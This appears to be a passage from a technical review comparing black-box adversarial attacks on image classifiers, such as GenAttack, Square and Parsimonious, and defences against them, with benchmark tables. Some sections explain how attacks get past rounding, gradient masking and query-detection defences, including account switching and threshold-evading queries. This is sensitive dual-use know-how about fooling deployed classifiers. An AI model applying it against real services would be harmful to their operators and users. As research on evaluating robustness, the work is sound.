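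The defence also cut the classifier's accuracy on unaltered images from 80% to 40%, because the network had not been retrained on rebuilt images. Few people would use a classifier this inaccurate, so the 70% result helps show whether GenAttack can cope with random scores but is weak evidence of how it would perform against a version of the defence that someone might deploy.

### Gradient masking and the gradient-free explanation

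Alzantot and colleagues say GenAttack gets these results because it uses no gradients and keeps a population, which they say makes it "impervious to gradient obfuscation". Athalye and colleagues coined the term for gradient masking that a defence's design makes unavoidable. Gradient masking leaves the attacker without a useful gradient, even though adversarial examples still exist. Rounding, for example, produces a function made of flat steps, whose gradient is zero almost everywhere. A random transformation gives a different gradient each time, and a long chain of computations can make the gradient vanish or explode.

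White-box attacks can get around this. Athalye and colleagues ran the rounding or compression as usual but left it out when they computed the gradient, and for random defences they averaged gradients over many random choices. Their targeted attacks then succeeded on every ImageNet image against the same family of input transformations that GenAttack faced. Seven of nine defences accepted at the ICLR conference in 2018 relied on obfuscated gradients, and these methods defeated six of the seven completely and one partly.

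A black-box attacker can't take the defence apart like this, but it doesn't need backpropagation. ZOO and NES estimate gradients from output scores, the same information that GenAttack uses. Their success depends on whether their changes to the image still affect the scores after the defence has acted.

ZOO's changes are mostly too small to cross a rounding threshold. With the step of 0.0001 that Chen and colleagues used, its two test images differ by 0.0002 in a single value. Rounding to eight levels creates seven thresholds, and the chance that one lies between the two values is about 1 in 700. If none does, the network receives the same image twice and the estimated slope is zero. If one does, the network's input changes by a whole level, but the slope is calculated as if it had changed by 0.0002, so the estimate is about 700 times too large. On ImageNet, ZOO's coarser grid makes crossings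 more common, but the estimates are just as erratic. Even saving the image in an 8-bit format would hide most of ZOO's steps, since 0.0001 is about a fortieth of one brightness step.

NES changes every value at once, so even with its usual noise standard deviation of 0.001, the two images in a pair typically differ in the level of about 3,000 of Inception-v3's 268,203 values. GenAttack's smallest ImageNet mutations move several hundred values across a threshold. NES also has an advantage here because it estimates the slope of an average score, which changes smoothly even when the score itself changes in steps.

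Experiments support this reasoning. In *NATTACK*, Li, Li and colleagues (2019) ran untargeted attacks with ZOO and NES on many defended networks. One of the defences, thermometer encoding, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros showing which thresholds it exceeds, so only changes that cross a threshold have any effect. The success rates include:

| Classifier | Images | ZOO | NES |
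|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | CIFAR-10 | 99.3% | 96.8% |
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 0% | 96.5% |
| Random removal of neurons | CIFAR-10 | 5.9% | 96.2% |
| No defence | ImageNet | 62.1% | 100% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 6.7% | 45.9% |
| Input transformations | ImageNet | 38.3% | 66.5% |

Thermometer encoding is the clearest test, since it reduced ZOO's success from nearly every image to none and barely affected NES, although both attacks estimate gradients. The GenAttack comparison is less clear. If the bit-depth test also used 100 images, chance alone could nearly explain ZOO's drop from 18% to 8%.

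Random defences weaken ZOO because dividing the difference between two noisy scores by 0.0002 also magnifies the noise, to about 7,000 times its original size. NES handled random removal of neurons well, but failed on more than half the images with random resizing and padding. Li and colleagues suggest that its estimates are unreliable on networks whose output doesn't change smoothly. Their own attack still estimates a gradient, but uses NES to shift the centre of a cloud of perturbations and treats clipping to the distortion limit as part of the function it is optimising. It succeeded on 96.5% of images with random resizing and on all those with input transformations.

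*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) provides an even more direct comparison for JPEG. It used a gradient estimator called SPSA, which randomly adds or subtracts a fixed amount at every pixel value. The amount was 0.01, apparently on a scale from 0 to 1, or 100 times ZOO's step. With JPEG at quality 75, an ImageNet classifier kept 15% accuracy against transferred adversarial examples but 0% against SPSA. The L∞ limit was 2 brightness steps, 19 times smaller than GenAttack's limit of 0.15. But the attack was untargeted, which is much easier, and its settings allowed about 1.6 million queries per image.

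Uesato and colleagues also compared SPSA with NES on an undefended ImageNet network and found almost identical results at every query budget, so NES would probably defeat JPEG too. Alzantot and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, GenAttack was the first black-box algorithm to get past such defences. This isn't true for JPEG, because Uesato and colleagues' paper appeared in February 2018, three months before the first version of *GenAttack*.

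These results rule out the absence of gradients as the main explanation. Attacks that change many values by a noticeable amount get past rounding, whether or not they use the scores to estimate a gradient. The role of the population is untested, because Alzantot and colleagues didn't run NES, AutoZOOM or a single-candidate version of GenAttack against any of these defences.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends gradient-free attacks as a check on other tests. If an attack without gradients succeeds where a white-box attack fails, the defence is probably masking its gradients. The paper also names randomised models as the most common reason gradient-free attacks fail.

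### Detecting an attack from its queries

Other defences look for the thousands of similar images that query attacks send. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) introduced a detector that stores past queries and raises an alarm when new ones are too close to them. A trained network reduces each image to a short list of numbers, and the detector measures the distance to the nearest earlier lists. According to *Blacklight* (2020), this method needed so many computing resources that it was limited to small datasets such as CIFAR-10. The detector also reset after each alarm, so it caught only a small share of an attack's queries, and an attacker with several accounts could continue.

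Blacklight replaces the trained network with hashes, short codes that are identical for identical content. It rounds the pixel values, hashes each short stretch of the image, and compares a sample of these hashes with those from every user's past queries, so changing accounts doesn't help an attacker.

GenAttack looks easy for such a detector to catch. Any two of its candidates differ by at most 2δmax in each value, which is 0.1 on ImageNet. With the paper's CIFAR-10 settings, mutation leaves 95% of a child's values unchanged, so if the child starts as a copy of one parent, a stretch of 20 values has a 36% chance of reaching the next generation intact. Rounding makes further matches likely.

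Detection works by cutting off an attacker's access to scores. It doesn't change the scores that the service returns, so GenAttack can still rank those candidates. If the service refuses every suspicious query, GenAttack keeps its best candidate but gets no scores for that candidate's children, and the search stops. If the service instead closes an account at each alarm, an attack of median length on ImageNet could need thousands of accounts.

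An attacker can respond by making queries less alike. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) describes adaptive attacks that tune the direction and size of their changes to stay just below the detector's threshold, and notes that comparing queries one pair at a time also causes false alarms. GenAttack could adapt by raising its mutation rate and range, but larger mutations disrupt more of what a child inherits, and the L∞ limit still caps the difference between candidates.

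*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) addresses the false alarms. A surveillance camera also sends many nearly identical images, but its scores should not depend on earlier scores as an attacker's do. The detector first looks for similar queries, using hashes with a secret random element, and then checks whether the class probabilities are correlated over time. GenAttack should show this correlation, because each generation is bred from the highest-scoring images of the last and the target class's probability tends to rise.

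Lee and colleagues report detection rates of up to 100% with a false positive rate of at most 6%, compared with 97% and 42% for an earlier detector. They name four attacks in these tests (Boundary Attack, HSJA, SimBA and Square Attack), none of which uses a genetic algorithm. No one seems to have published a test of GenAttack against a stateful detector.

### Noise in the images or the scores

A defender can also answer every query but make the answers less reliable. Aithal and Li's tests with noisy scores are the main published evidence of how this affects GenAttack. Noise hinders the attack most in its early stages, while the target class's probability is tiny.

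Noise added to the image before classification works differently. It shifts the target's log odds by a similar amount throughout the attack, so it can mislead selection late in the search as well as early. A linear model with d weights of equal size m gives an idea of how much noise a defender needs. Noise with standard deviation ν on every value typically shifts the output by mν√d, while a mutation typically shifts it by

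m · αδmax · √(ρd/3).

With the paper's CIFAR-10 settings, the two are equal when ν is about 0.0065, which is less than two brightness steps. Selection then still achieves about 71% of its usual gain per generation, because the best-scoring child is often a good one. When ν is 0.02, or five brightness steps, selection achieves about 31%, and the attack would need roughly three times as many generations. These figures assume that the attacker scores the elite again each generation. If the elite kept an old score that was high by chance, the search would be slower still.

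The noise hides the progress from one generation to the next, but it has little effect on a finished adversarial example, because the effect of a well-chosen perturbation grows in proportion to d and that of random noise only in proportion to √d. Fu and colleagues point out that input noise can also change the label of an ordinary image, so a defender has to limit how much to add. There seem to be no results for GenAttack against plain input noise. The closest is the experiment with total variance minimisation, where the attack with averaged fitness still succeeded 70% of the time but needed many queries.

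Defences that distort the scores without changing the predicted label, such as the Dashed Line Defense, avoid this loss of accuracy. Fu and colleagues' implementation changes only the highest score, which may leave a gap for targeted attacks. If the service doesn't rescale the scores to add up to 1, the attacker sees the target label's true score until that label ranks first. The attacker could rank candidates by that score alone, and the defence would not affect the choice of parents or the elite. Even if the service does rescale the scores, the ratios between the target's probability and those of other labels below first place stay the same, so some usable information remains.

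## Comparison with attacks that do not keep a population

GenAttack uses five queries per generation to maintain its population, whereas four other attacks improve a single image. The Parsimonious attack and the Square Attack allow only two changes to each pixel value, +δmax and −δmax. The Frank-Wolfe attack and an attack based on BOBYQA, a general-purpose optimisation program, use the scores to choose the direction in which to change the image. When Ughi and colleagues compared all five on targeted attacks with equal query limits, GenAttack came last in nearly every test.

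### The Parsimonious attack

In a linear model, the best perturbation changes every value by the L∞ limit, δmax, so it lies at a corner of the box of allowed perturbations. *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization* (Moon, An and Song, 2019) tested whether real attacks also end up at corners by running projected gradient descent on a CIFAR-10 network until it converged. This white-box attack repeats small gradient steps and clips the result. Most of the changes ended at +δmax or −δmax, although the method does not require this.

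An attacker who accepts this restriction only has to choose a sign for each value. There are still far too many combinations to try, so the Parsimonious attack chooses signs for whole blocks of pixels:

1. Start with −δmax everywhere and divide the perturbation into large square blocks, separately for each colour. On ImageNet the first grid is 8 by 8 in three colours, or 192 blocks.
2. Switch one block to +δmax, query the model, record how much the score improves and switch the block back. Do this for every block.
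3. Take the most promising block and measure it again. If it still beats the recorded gains of the others, switch it permanently. Continue until no switch helps.
4. Check whether returning any switched block to −δmax improves the score, and return those that do.
5. Split every block into four and repeat from step 2, until the attack succeeds or runs out of queries.

In practice the attack handles 64 blocks at a time, so it can start improving the image before it has tested all 192.

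Step 3 saves many queries, because an ordinary greedy search would remeasure every remaining block after each switch. The shortcut is safe only if the gain from switching a block never grows as other blocks change. Moon and colleagues show that this condition can fail even for a classifier with two input values. In their example, switching the second value gains 0.57 on its own but 1.43 after the first has changed. The attack can therefore overlook a block that has become useful. This seems to do little harm. On 100 CIFAR-10 images, a greedy search reached about the same loss as the white-box attack, and adding step 4 gave slightly better results.

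In targeted attacks on Inception-v3 with a δmax of 0.05, the Parsimonious attack succeeded on 99.9% of 1,000 images within 100,000 queries, with a median of 5,373 queries. GenAttack's median for the same network and L∞ limit was 11,081, about twice as many. The two tests used different images and target labels, but the Parsimonious test doesn't look unusually easy, since the gradient estimator NES needed a median of 12,650 queries in it, slightly more than the 11,550 that Ilyas and colleagues had reported.

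### The Square Attack

The Square Attack, by Andriushchenko, Croce, Flammarion and Hein, also searches only corners, but it picks its changes at random. It starts from vertical stripes of +δmax and −δmax. At each step it chooses a square at a random position, sets the change to each colour channel within the square to +δmax or −δmax, and submits the image. It keeps the square only if the score improves. The squares become smaller as the search goes on.

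The Square Attack resembles GenAttack with a population of two and no crossover. In the linear model, that version of GenAttack needs about 40% fewer queries than one with a population of six. GenAttack's mutations, however, make small changes to values all over its grid, while the Square Attack makes the largest changes the limit allows in one part of the image.

### Frank-Wolfe and BOBYQA

The Frank-Wolfe attack is named after an optimisation method from the 1950s. It estimates the gradient from changes in the score along random directions, 25 at a time in the version that Ughi and colleagues tested. It then averages the new estimate with earlier ones to reduce noise, a technique called momentum. The attack moves the image part of the way toward the corner of the L∞ box given by the signs of the averaged gradient. A straight line between two points in the box stays inside it, so the attack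 never has to clip the result to the L∞ limit.

BOBYQA, short for Bound Optimization BY Quadratic Approximation, is a program that Michael Powell published in 2009 for problems where derivatives are unavailable. It fits a formula to the scores it has already seen:

m(x + p) = a + cᵀp + ½ pᵀMp

Here x is the best image so far, p is a possible change to it, c contains the slopes and M describes the curvature. The program chooses a, c and M so that the formula reproduces the measured scores. It then finds the p that minimises m within a trust region, a neighbourhood where the formula should be accurate. It queries the model at that point, replaces one of the old measurements with the new one and fits the formula again.

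A full quadratic formula for a CIFAR-10 image would have about 4.7 million coefficients, and determining them all would take as many queries. BOBYQA can use fewer queries, but people typically use it for at most a few hundred variables, according to Royer (2026) in *Revisiting derivative-free optimization algorithms in the context of black-box adversarial attacks*. The attack therefore works on 25 blocks of pixels at a time. It starts with a 2-by-2 grid of blocks for each of three colours, and each new grid has four times as many blocks. Within a grid, it begins with the areas of highest contrast because that order worked better than a random one on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

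Although the attack is named for a quadratic formula, it leaves M at zero and fits a linear one to 26 scores. It does so because, in Ughi, Abrol and Tanner (2020), *A Model-Based Derivative-Free Approach to Black-Box Adversarial Examples*, a version with curvature terms reduced the loss no further per round than the linear one and needed about twice as many queries to set up. Fitting the linear formula amounts to estimating one slope per block, much as ZOO does for single pixel values, but with much larger steps.

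### GenAttack against the four rivals

All the attacks in the comparison were against ResNet50 networks. For CIFAR-10, Ughi and colleagues took ten images from each class and tried all nine wrong labels for each image, which gives 900 attacks per value of δmax. For ImageNet, they chose target labels at random and ran 160 attacks on an ordinary network and 200 on a defended one. Each attack could use up to 3,000 queries on CIFAR-10 and 15,000 on ImageNet. The defended network was adversarially trained on examples made for the network itself, which is a harder test than the ensemble adversarial training that GenAttack overcame in its own paper.

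The three best attacks had these success rates:

| Network | δmax | Queries | Square | Parsimonious | BOBYQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 0.05 | 1,000 | 97% | 94% | 88% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 0.005 | 3,000 | 20% | about 13% | about 13% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | 0.05 | 3,000 | 25% | 29% | 23% |
| ImageNet, adversarially trained | 0.1 | 15,000 | 7% | 33% | 24% |

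GenAttack had the lowest success rate of the five attacks in every setting except ImageNet with a δmax of 0.1, where it beat Frank-Wolfe. In the other settings, the other attacks' success rates are therefore upper bounds on GenAttack's. On the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with a δmax of 0.05, GenAttack must have succeeded less than 23% of the time. On the ordinary ImageNet network with the same δmax, the Square Attack succeeded 1.66 times as often as Frank-Wolfe. Since no rate can exceed 100%, Frank-Wolfe succeeded at most 60% of the time, and GenAttack succeeded less often than Frank-Wolfe.

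This doesn't contradict the 100% success rate in GenAttack's own ImageNet test, which allowed a million queries. The median there was 11,081 queries, so half of those attacks would have failed if that had been the limit. If GenAttack's query counts are log-normal and as skewed as those for NES, about 60% of its attacks would finish within 15,000 queries. The comparison shows that GenAttack is slow on many images, but not that it would fail on them with a larger budget.

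GenAttack's settings may have contributed to its poor result on CIFAR-10. Ughi and colleagues used the settings that each attack's authors suggest, and Alzantot's command for CIFAR-10 uses much smaller mutations than the paper does. If the comparison used that command, GenAttack could probably have done better with larger mutations. This difference can't explain the ImageNet result, because the recommended command for ImageNet uses the coarse grid and the shrinking mutations described in the paper.

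The order of the best attacks is less stable than GenAttack's last place. The Square Attack did best on the ordinary ImageNet network, beating the Parsimonious attack by 4.5 percentage points on average, but was hurt far more by adversarial training. On ImageNet at the smallest limit, BOBYQA succeeded 1.42 times as often as the Square Attack. The journal version, *An empirical study of derivative-free-optimization algorithms*, tests how much chance affects the results by repeatedly drawing random samples from the recorded attacks. The curves hardly moved on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet the ranges overlapped at low limits. With a δmax of 0.01, there was only 70% confidence that BOBYQA was better than the Square Attack.

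GenAttack had the lowest running time per query. In the journal version's timings, 1,000 queries took 11.7 seconds with GenAttack, 12.7 with the Square Attack, 18.6 with Frank-Wolfe, 43.7 with BOBYQA and 51.8 with the Parsimonious attack. The accompanying text ranks the Square Attack first, which doesn't match these figures. The times come from only ten attacks, using code not optimised for speed, and GenAttack's small lead over the Square Attack matters little because it needs many more queries.

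### Why searching the corners saves queries

Ughi and colleagues conclude that attacks restricted to the corners of the L∞ box generally work better. Part of the reason is that these attacks change every value by the full δmax. In the final paper, GenAttack starts with uniform noise between −δmax and δmax, which has a typical size of δmax/√3. In a linear model, random noise at the corners shifts the output 1.7 times as far. Even if GenAttack found the right sign for every value, uniformly distributed sizes would give only half of the largest possible shift. Clipping eventually pushes many of GenAttack's values to the limit, but a corner search has every value there from the first query.

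A corner search also takes much larger steps than GenAttack. Switching a value from −δmax to +δmax changes it by 2δmax, which is 9 to 23 times the size of a typical mutation in GenAttack's ImageNet attack. Such a mutation changes a grid value by 0.23δmax at the start, when α is 0.4, and by 0.09δmax once α has fallen to 0.15.

The Parsimonious attack gains a further advantage by testing blocks separately. GenAttack changes thousands of values at once and gets a single score, so it has to keep or reject helpful and harmful changes together. In a linear model, the Parsimonious attack can find the best sign for all 192 of its first blocks in about 400 queries, including the repeated measurements. If all the weights within each block share a sign, this produces the largest shift any perturbation could. In the same 400 queries, or about 80 generations, GenAttack would reach about 9% of that shift.

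If neighbouring weights instead have random signs, the best combination of blocks achieves only about 2% of the largest shift, and GenAttack, with its finer grid, would reach about 3%. The Parsimonious attack's advantage therefore depends on large blocks as well as corners, and on the classifier responding similarly to neighbouring pixels.

Ughi and colleagues also tested the three best attacks when changing values separately instead of in blocks. Each attack could change only 1,000 values of each CIFAR-10 image, in the areas of highest contrast. The two corner searches performed almost identically when δmax was large. The Parsimonious attack did better than the Square Attack at a δmax of 0.05, and BOBYQA did better than both when δmax was smaller. On ImageNet, no attack succeeded within 15,000 queries when it could change so few values. The experiment didn't include GenAttack, so it doesn't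 show how much of GenAttack's disadvantage would remain without blocks.

The journal version suggests two reasons for the results at small limits. Fewer corners fool the network, and a linear formula becomes more accurate. The results are probably best explained by measuring slopes, which takes fewer queries than random trials to find a corner that works when there are few of them. The linear formula's greater accuracy can't mean that the best perturbation moves away from the corners, because in a linear model it is always at one. BOBYQA itself usually reaches a corner of the region it is searching within five steps.

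### An earlier test with different networks

The first BOBYQA paper made a similar comparison of GenAttack, the Parsimonious attack and the Square Attack, but left out Frank-Wolfe. Its networks were closer to those in GenAttack's own experiments. It used Inception-v3 for ImageNet, and the design that Chen and colleagues had tested ZOO on for MNIST and CIFAR-10. The defences also differed. The MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks used defensive distillation, which trains a network on the output probabilities of another, and the defended Inception-v3 used an earlier form of adversarial training.

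The simpler attacks needed the fewest queries when the perturbation limit, δmax, was large, and BOBYQA did best when it was small. On CIFAR-10 with a δmax of 0.02 and 3,000 queries, BOBYQA succeeded 1.15 times as often as the Square Attack on the ordinary network and 1.59 times as often on the distilled one. Ughi and colleagues concluded that fitting a model, as BOBYQA does, is the better choice whenever a smaller limit or a defence makes the task harder.

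The later study supports only part of this. On ResNet50, the Square Attack beat BOBYQA on ordinary CIFAR-10 images even with a δmax of 0.005, and the Parsimonious attack did best on defended networks. By then, the BOBYQA attack used a coarser first grid and 25 blocks at a time instead of 50, but the networks and defences had changed too. With the earlier defences, attacks at large limits on MNIST and ImageNet succeeded more often against the defended networks than against the ordinary ones, which Ughi and colleagues attribute to the defences' focus on small perturbations.

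### Untargeted attacks in 2026

The Square Attack was still the main benchmark for score-based attacks in September 2026, when Krone and colleagues compared it with RIBA, their attack based on reinforcement learning. RIBA keeps a mean and a spread for each value of the perturbation and draws new candidates from that distribution. A very small neural network learns from earlier scores to predict a candidate's score, and RIBA adjusts the distribution 120 times per query to improve the predicted score. Like BOBYQA, it uses a model of past scores to save queries. It keeps values within the L∞ limit with a smooth function that flattens near ±δmax, so the perturbation can approach a corner of the allowed region but never reach it.

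The limits were 0.031 for CIFAR-10 and 0.05 for ImageNet, with at most 10,000 queries. SimBA, an older attack, adds or subtracts one randomly chosen pattern at a time. All these results are for untargeted attacks:

| Network | Attack | Success | Mean queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | SimBA | 99.8% | 233 | 116 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Square | 100% | 147 | 67 |
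| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | RIBA | 100% | 107 | 50 |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | SimBA | 84.8% | 1,567 | 1,021 |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | Square | 99.6% | 221 | 31 |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | RIBA | 99.2% | 239 | 66 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | SimBA | 80.4% | 1,154 | 690 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | Square | 99.9% | 204 | 102 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | RIBA | 100% | 311 | 79 |

RIBA beat the Square Attack most clearly on ResNet-18, the network Krone and colleagues used to tune RIBA's settings. On ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, RIBA needed 23% fewer queries by the median but 52% more by the mean. The Square Attack's median on ViT-B/16 was more than three times its median on Inception-v3. Krone and colleagues think this is because the attack's starting pattern suits convolutional networks, the older type it was designed for. RIBA did better on the hardest images for Inception-v3. For the slowest 5% of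 each attack's images, RIBA's median was 1,484 queries and the Square Attack's was 2,442.

RIBA scores candidates by the difference between two log probabilities, much like the fitness function in the first version of GenAttack. In one test, removing the logarithm raised RIBA's average on CIFAR-10 from 107 queries to 579. This supports Alzantot and colleagues' decision to use logarithms, although RIBA learns from its scores differently.

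RIBA can submit queries in batches. With eight candidates per batch, it needed 24 batches on average, or about 190 queries, instead of 107 queries submitted one at a time. Krone and colleagues also describe this ability as unique to RIBA, but GenAttack can submit all the children of a generation at once, and NES can do the same with its noisy copies.

Royer's group is trying to make direct search, a general optimisation method, practical for large images. Direct search tries steps in several directions, keeps one that helps enough, and otherwise halves the step size. With fixed directions, the known upper limit on the number of queries grows with the square of the number of values being optimised. With random directions, it grows only in proportion to that number, but this is still too slow for images, so the group restricts the perturbation to a matrix of low rank. A 32 by 32 matrix of rank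 3, for example, needs 192 numbers instead of 1,024. In early tests on 75 CIFAR-10 images, fixed directions worked well at low rank and random ones at higher rank. The tests used distortion limits other than L∞, so their results can't be compared with GenAttack's.

### Targeted attacks in 2025

Targeted attacks can take far more queries than untargeted ones, so their query counts don't belong in the same table. On the same network and with the same L∞ limit, the Parsimonious attack used a median of 237 queries to produce any wrong label and 5,373 to produce a specific one.

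Sarkar, Ramesh Babu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Platform for Adversarial Black-box Attacks with Custom Distortion Filters*, list these results for targeted attacks on Inception-v3:

| Attack | Success | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|
| RLAB | 100% | 180 |
| Square | 100% | 1,112 |
| SignHunter | 100% | 1,115 |
| CG-Attack | 92.9% | 2,447 |
| NES | 79.4% | 4,944 |
| SimBA-DCT | 71.7% | 6,569 |
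| MetaAttack | 17.5% | 8,341 |

Sarkar and colleagues' own attack, RLAB, adds noise to some small patches of the image and removes it from others. To choose the patches, it first tests how much noise on each one changes the classifier's output. A 224-by-224-pixel image has 12,544 patches of 2 by 2 pixels. The reported count of 180 queries appears to include only the attack's steps and not these tests, which they say add little overhead because a graphics card can run them in parallel. On a paid service, each test would be a query, so a single round would take more queries than GenAttack's median for an entire attack. RLAB also trains its agent beforehand on 80% of the validation images, and its largest pixel change in the untargeted ImageNet test was 0.07, above the usual limit of 0.05.

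The rest of the table also needs caution. Sarkar and colleagues write that the competing attacks had a limit of 10,000 queries, and the table lists NES as succeeding on 79.4% of images. In the tests by Moon and colleagues, on the same type of network, NES needed a median of 12,650 queries, so it must have fooled fewer than half of the images within 10,000. The two sets of tests can't have used the same conditions. The Square Attack's 1,112 queries may therefore also reflect an easier task than GenAttack's 11,081. Neither this table nor the 2026 comparison includes GenAttack.

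Even when the conditions match, averaging queries over successful attacks favours the weaker attack, because its failures on hard images don't count. Moon and colleagues correct for this by also averaging over only the images on which the weakest attack succeeded. In their untargeted test on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, NES succeeded on 29.5% of images with an average of 2,872 queries, and the Parsimonious attack on 48.0% with an average of 1,261. On the images where NES succeeded, the Parsimonious attack averaged only 247 queries, nearly 12 times fewer than NES, whereas the ordinary averages differ by a factor of little more than 2.

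## Later evolutionary and swarm attacks

Several research groups kept GenAttack's use of a population of candidates but changed how the attack scores them or makes new ones. Most of these groups ran untargeted attacks, which need far fewer queries than GenAttack's targeted attacks.

### POBA-GA

GenAttack's fitness ignores the size of a perturbation, as long as it stays within the L∞ limit. Chen, Su and colleagues (2019), in *POBA-GA*, dropped the fixed limit and made size part of the fitness. (Their first author is Jinyin Chen, not the Pin-Yu Chen of *ZOO*.) While a candidate still has its original label, its fitness is

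p(strongest other label) − p(original label).

Once the label is wrong, the attack also subtracts λZ/Zmax. Z measures the size of the perturbation by summing an S-shaped function of the change at each pixel. Zmax is the largest Z in the population at the first success, and λ is 3 in the main experiments. The attack therefore first looks for any wrong label, then shrinks the perturbation.

On Inception-v3, POBA-GA succeeded on 95% of 250 images. It averaged 471 queries to reach a wrong label and 3,573 in total, so it used 87% of its queries to shrink the perturbation. AutoZOOM needed 1,701 queries to reach a wrong label but succeeded on every image. Chen, Su and colleagues didn't test GenAttack. Their targeted attack succeeded on 80% of 50 images, but they don't report its query count.

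The published selection rule divides each fitness by the total, which favours the worst candidates until the first success. The paper's example doesn't show this problem because all its values are positive. The search can still progress because only the fittest of the parents and children enter the next generation.

### MGAAttack

MGAAttack (2020) uses a microbial genetic algorithm, which has no generations. Each round compares two randomly drawn candidates. The fitter one stays unchanged, while the other takes some of the fitter one's values, mutates and returns to the population. Only one candidate changes, so each round needs one query, and the fittest candidate always survives. MGAAttack also restricts changes to plus or minus δmax and uses a substitute network, so its query counts don't isolate the microbial algorithm's contribution.

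### AdversarialPSO

Particle swarm optimisation replaces parents and children with particles that move. Each particle is a perturbed image x with a velocity v, and it remembers the best position it has visited, b. The swarm shares the best position that any particle has found, g. In every round the velocity becomes

v ← w·v + c₁r₁(g − x) + c₂r₂(b − x),

where w, c₁ and c₂ are fixed weights and r₁ and r₂ are random numbers between 0 and 1. The standard method then adds v to x. Mosli, Wright and colleagues (2019), in *They Might Not Be Giants*, used only the sign of v, and moved each pixel value by a random fraction of a set step. Their attack, AdversarialPSO, also mutates particles occasionally. After it succeeds, it tries to remove unnecessary changes.

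Mosli and colleagues compared AdversarialPSO with GenAttack's published code, which they stopped after 5,000 generations on ImageNet. AdversarialPSO needed about a third as many queries on MNIST and ImageNet, and 10% fewer on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet it succeeded on only 82% of images, but GenAttack managed 75% with the shorter limit. These are the untargeted results for AdversarialPSO, though. The last column of the table adds its targeted results, which come from a separate test:

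| Images | AdversarialPSO, untargeted | GenAttack | AdversarialPSO, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96.3%, 593 queries | 94.5%, 1,801 queries | 72.6%, 1,882 queries |
| CIFAR-10 | 99.6%, 1,224 queries | 98.1%, 1,360 queries | 72.0%, 6,512 queries |
| ImageNet | 82.0%, 2,833 queries | 74.7%, 8,590 queries | – |

Mosli and colleagues don't say whether they ran GenAttack as a targeted attack, but they almost certainly did. They used its recommended settings, and the ImageNet example included with the code is targeted. Their results are also consistent with a targeted attack. If GenAttack's targeted query counts are log-normal and as skewed as those for NES, 5,000 generations should give a success rate of about 75% and an average of about 9,000 queries. They measured 74.7% and 8,590.

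The main comparison is therefore between an untargeted attack and a targeted one. When both attacks are targeted, GenAttack does better on the small datasets. On CIFAR-10, it succeeded far more often than AdversarialPSO and used about a fifth as many queries. AdversarialPSO has no targeted result on ImageNet.

The limits on pixel changes also differed. AdversarialPSO started with an L∞ limit of 0.5 on MNIST, compared with 0.3 in the GenAttack paper. On CIFAR-10 both started at 0.05, but AdversarialPSO doubled its limit and its step size whenever five rounds passed without improvement. Mosli and colleagues don't give a limit for ImageNet.

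### QuEry Attack

*An Evolutionary, Gradient-Free, Query-Efficient, Black-Box Algorithm for Generating Adversarial Instances* (Lapid, Haramaty and Sipper, 2022) introduced QuEry Attack, which combines a genetic algorithm with the stripes and squares of the Square Attack. Its population has 70 candidates. Each candidate starts with random stripes, and mutation adds a random square.

To choose a parent, QuEry Attack draws 25 candidates at random and takes the fittest. If the 25 are all different, the best candidate in the population is chosen about 36% of the time, however large its lead. GenAttack at τ = 0.1 can choose a candidate with a large lead nearly every time. QuEry Attack's crossover swaps the stretch of pixels that lies between two random positions, so neighbouring pixels in a row usually stay together. Its fitness function compares the original label's score with that of the highest-scoring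 other label and adds a penalty for L2 distance.

Lapid and colleagues didn't test GenAttack, because their attack is untargeted. They compared QuEry Attack with the Square Attack on 200 ImageNet images, with these success rates and median query counts:

| Network | L∞ limit | QuEry Attack | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.047 | 100%, 22 queries | 95.5%, 32 queries |
| Inception-v3 | 0.024 | 99.5%, 276 queries | 99.0%, 263 queries |
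| ResNet-50 | 0.047 | 100%, 13 queries | 100%, 26 queries |
| ResNet-50 | 0.024 | 100%, 211 queries | 99.0%, 248 queries |
| VGG-16 | 0.047 | 100%, 1 query | 100%, 5 queries |
| VGG-16 | 0.024 | 100%, 77 queries | 100%, 86 queries |

At the larger limit, every median for QuEry Attack is below 70, the size of its population. At least half of its attacks therefore succeeded with a random striped image, before any selection or crossover. Evolution contributes meaningfully only at the smaller limit, where the two attacks have similar medians.

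QuEry Attack has a clearer advantage on CIFAR-10, but the Square Attack's results there look wrong. On Inception-v3, the Square Attack's success rate fell from 95.5% to 89.5% as the perturbation limit rose from 0.024 to 0.094. A larger limit allows every perturbation that a smaller one does, so it should make the attack easier. Krone and colleagues got 100% success from the Square Attack on a different CIFAR-10 network, with a limit of 0.031 and fewer queries.

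### Evolving the input to an image generator

Nesmachnow and Toutouh (2025), in *Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms*, generated new images instead of adding noise to existing ones. They used a generative adversarial network (GAN), which turns a list of random numbers into a realistic image. Their generators also take a class as input, such as "3" or "airplane". The attack evolves the list of numbers and succeeds if the classifier gives the image any label other than the requested class.

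In Nesmachnow and Toutouh's attack, each candidate is a list of 100 numbers for handwritten digits or 80 for CIFAR-10, while the images themselves have 784 and 3,072 pixel values. Each parent is the best of three randomly drawn candidates, crossover swaps a stretch of the list between parents, and mutation adds Gaussian noise. They tried two fitness functions. One rewards a low top probability, and the other rewards a near tie between the top two labels and a low probability for the requested class.

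The second function worked better, with success rates of 35% for digits and 75% for CIFAR-10, against 24% and 58% for the first. These rates are shares of all the images the search generated, whereas GenAttack's is the share of original images for which it found at least one adversarial example, so the two can't be compared. The generator attack found adversarial examples for all ten digits, from 1,698 for the digit 9 to 108,399 for the digit 3.

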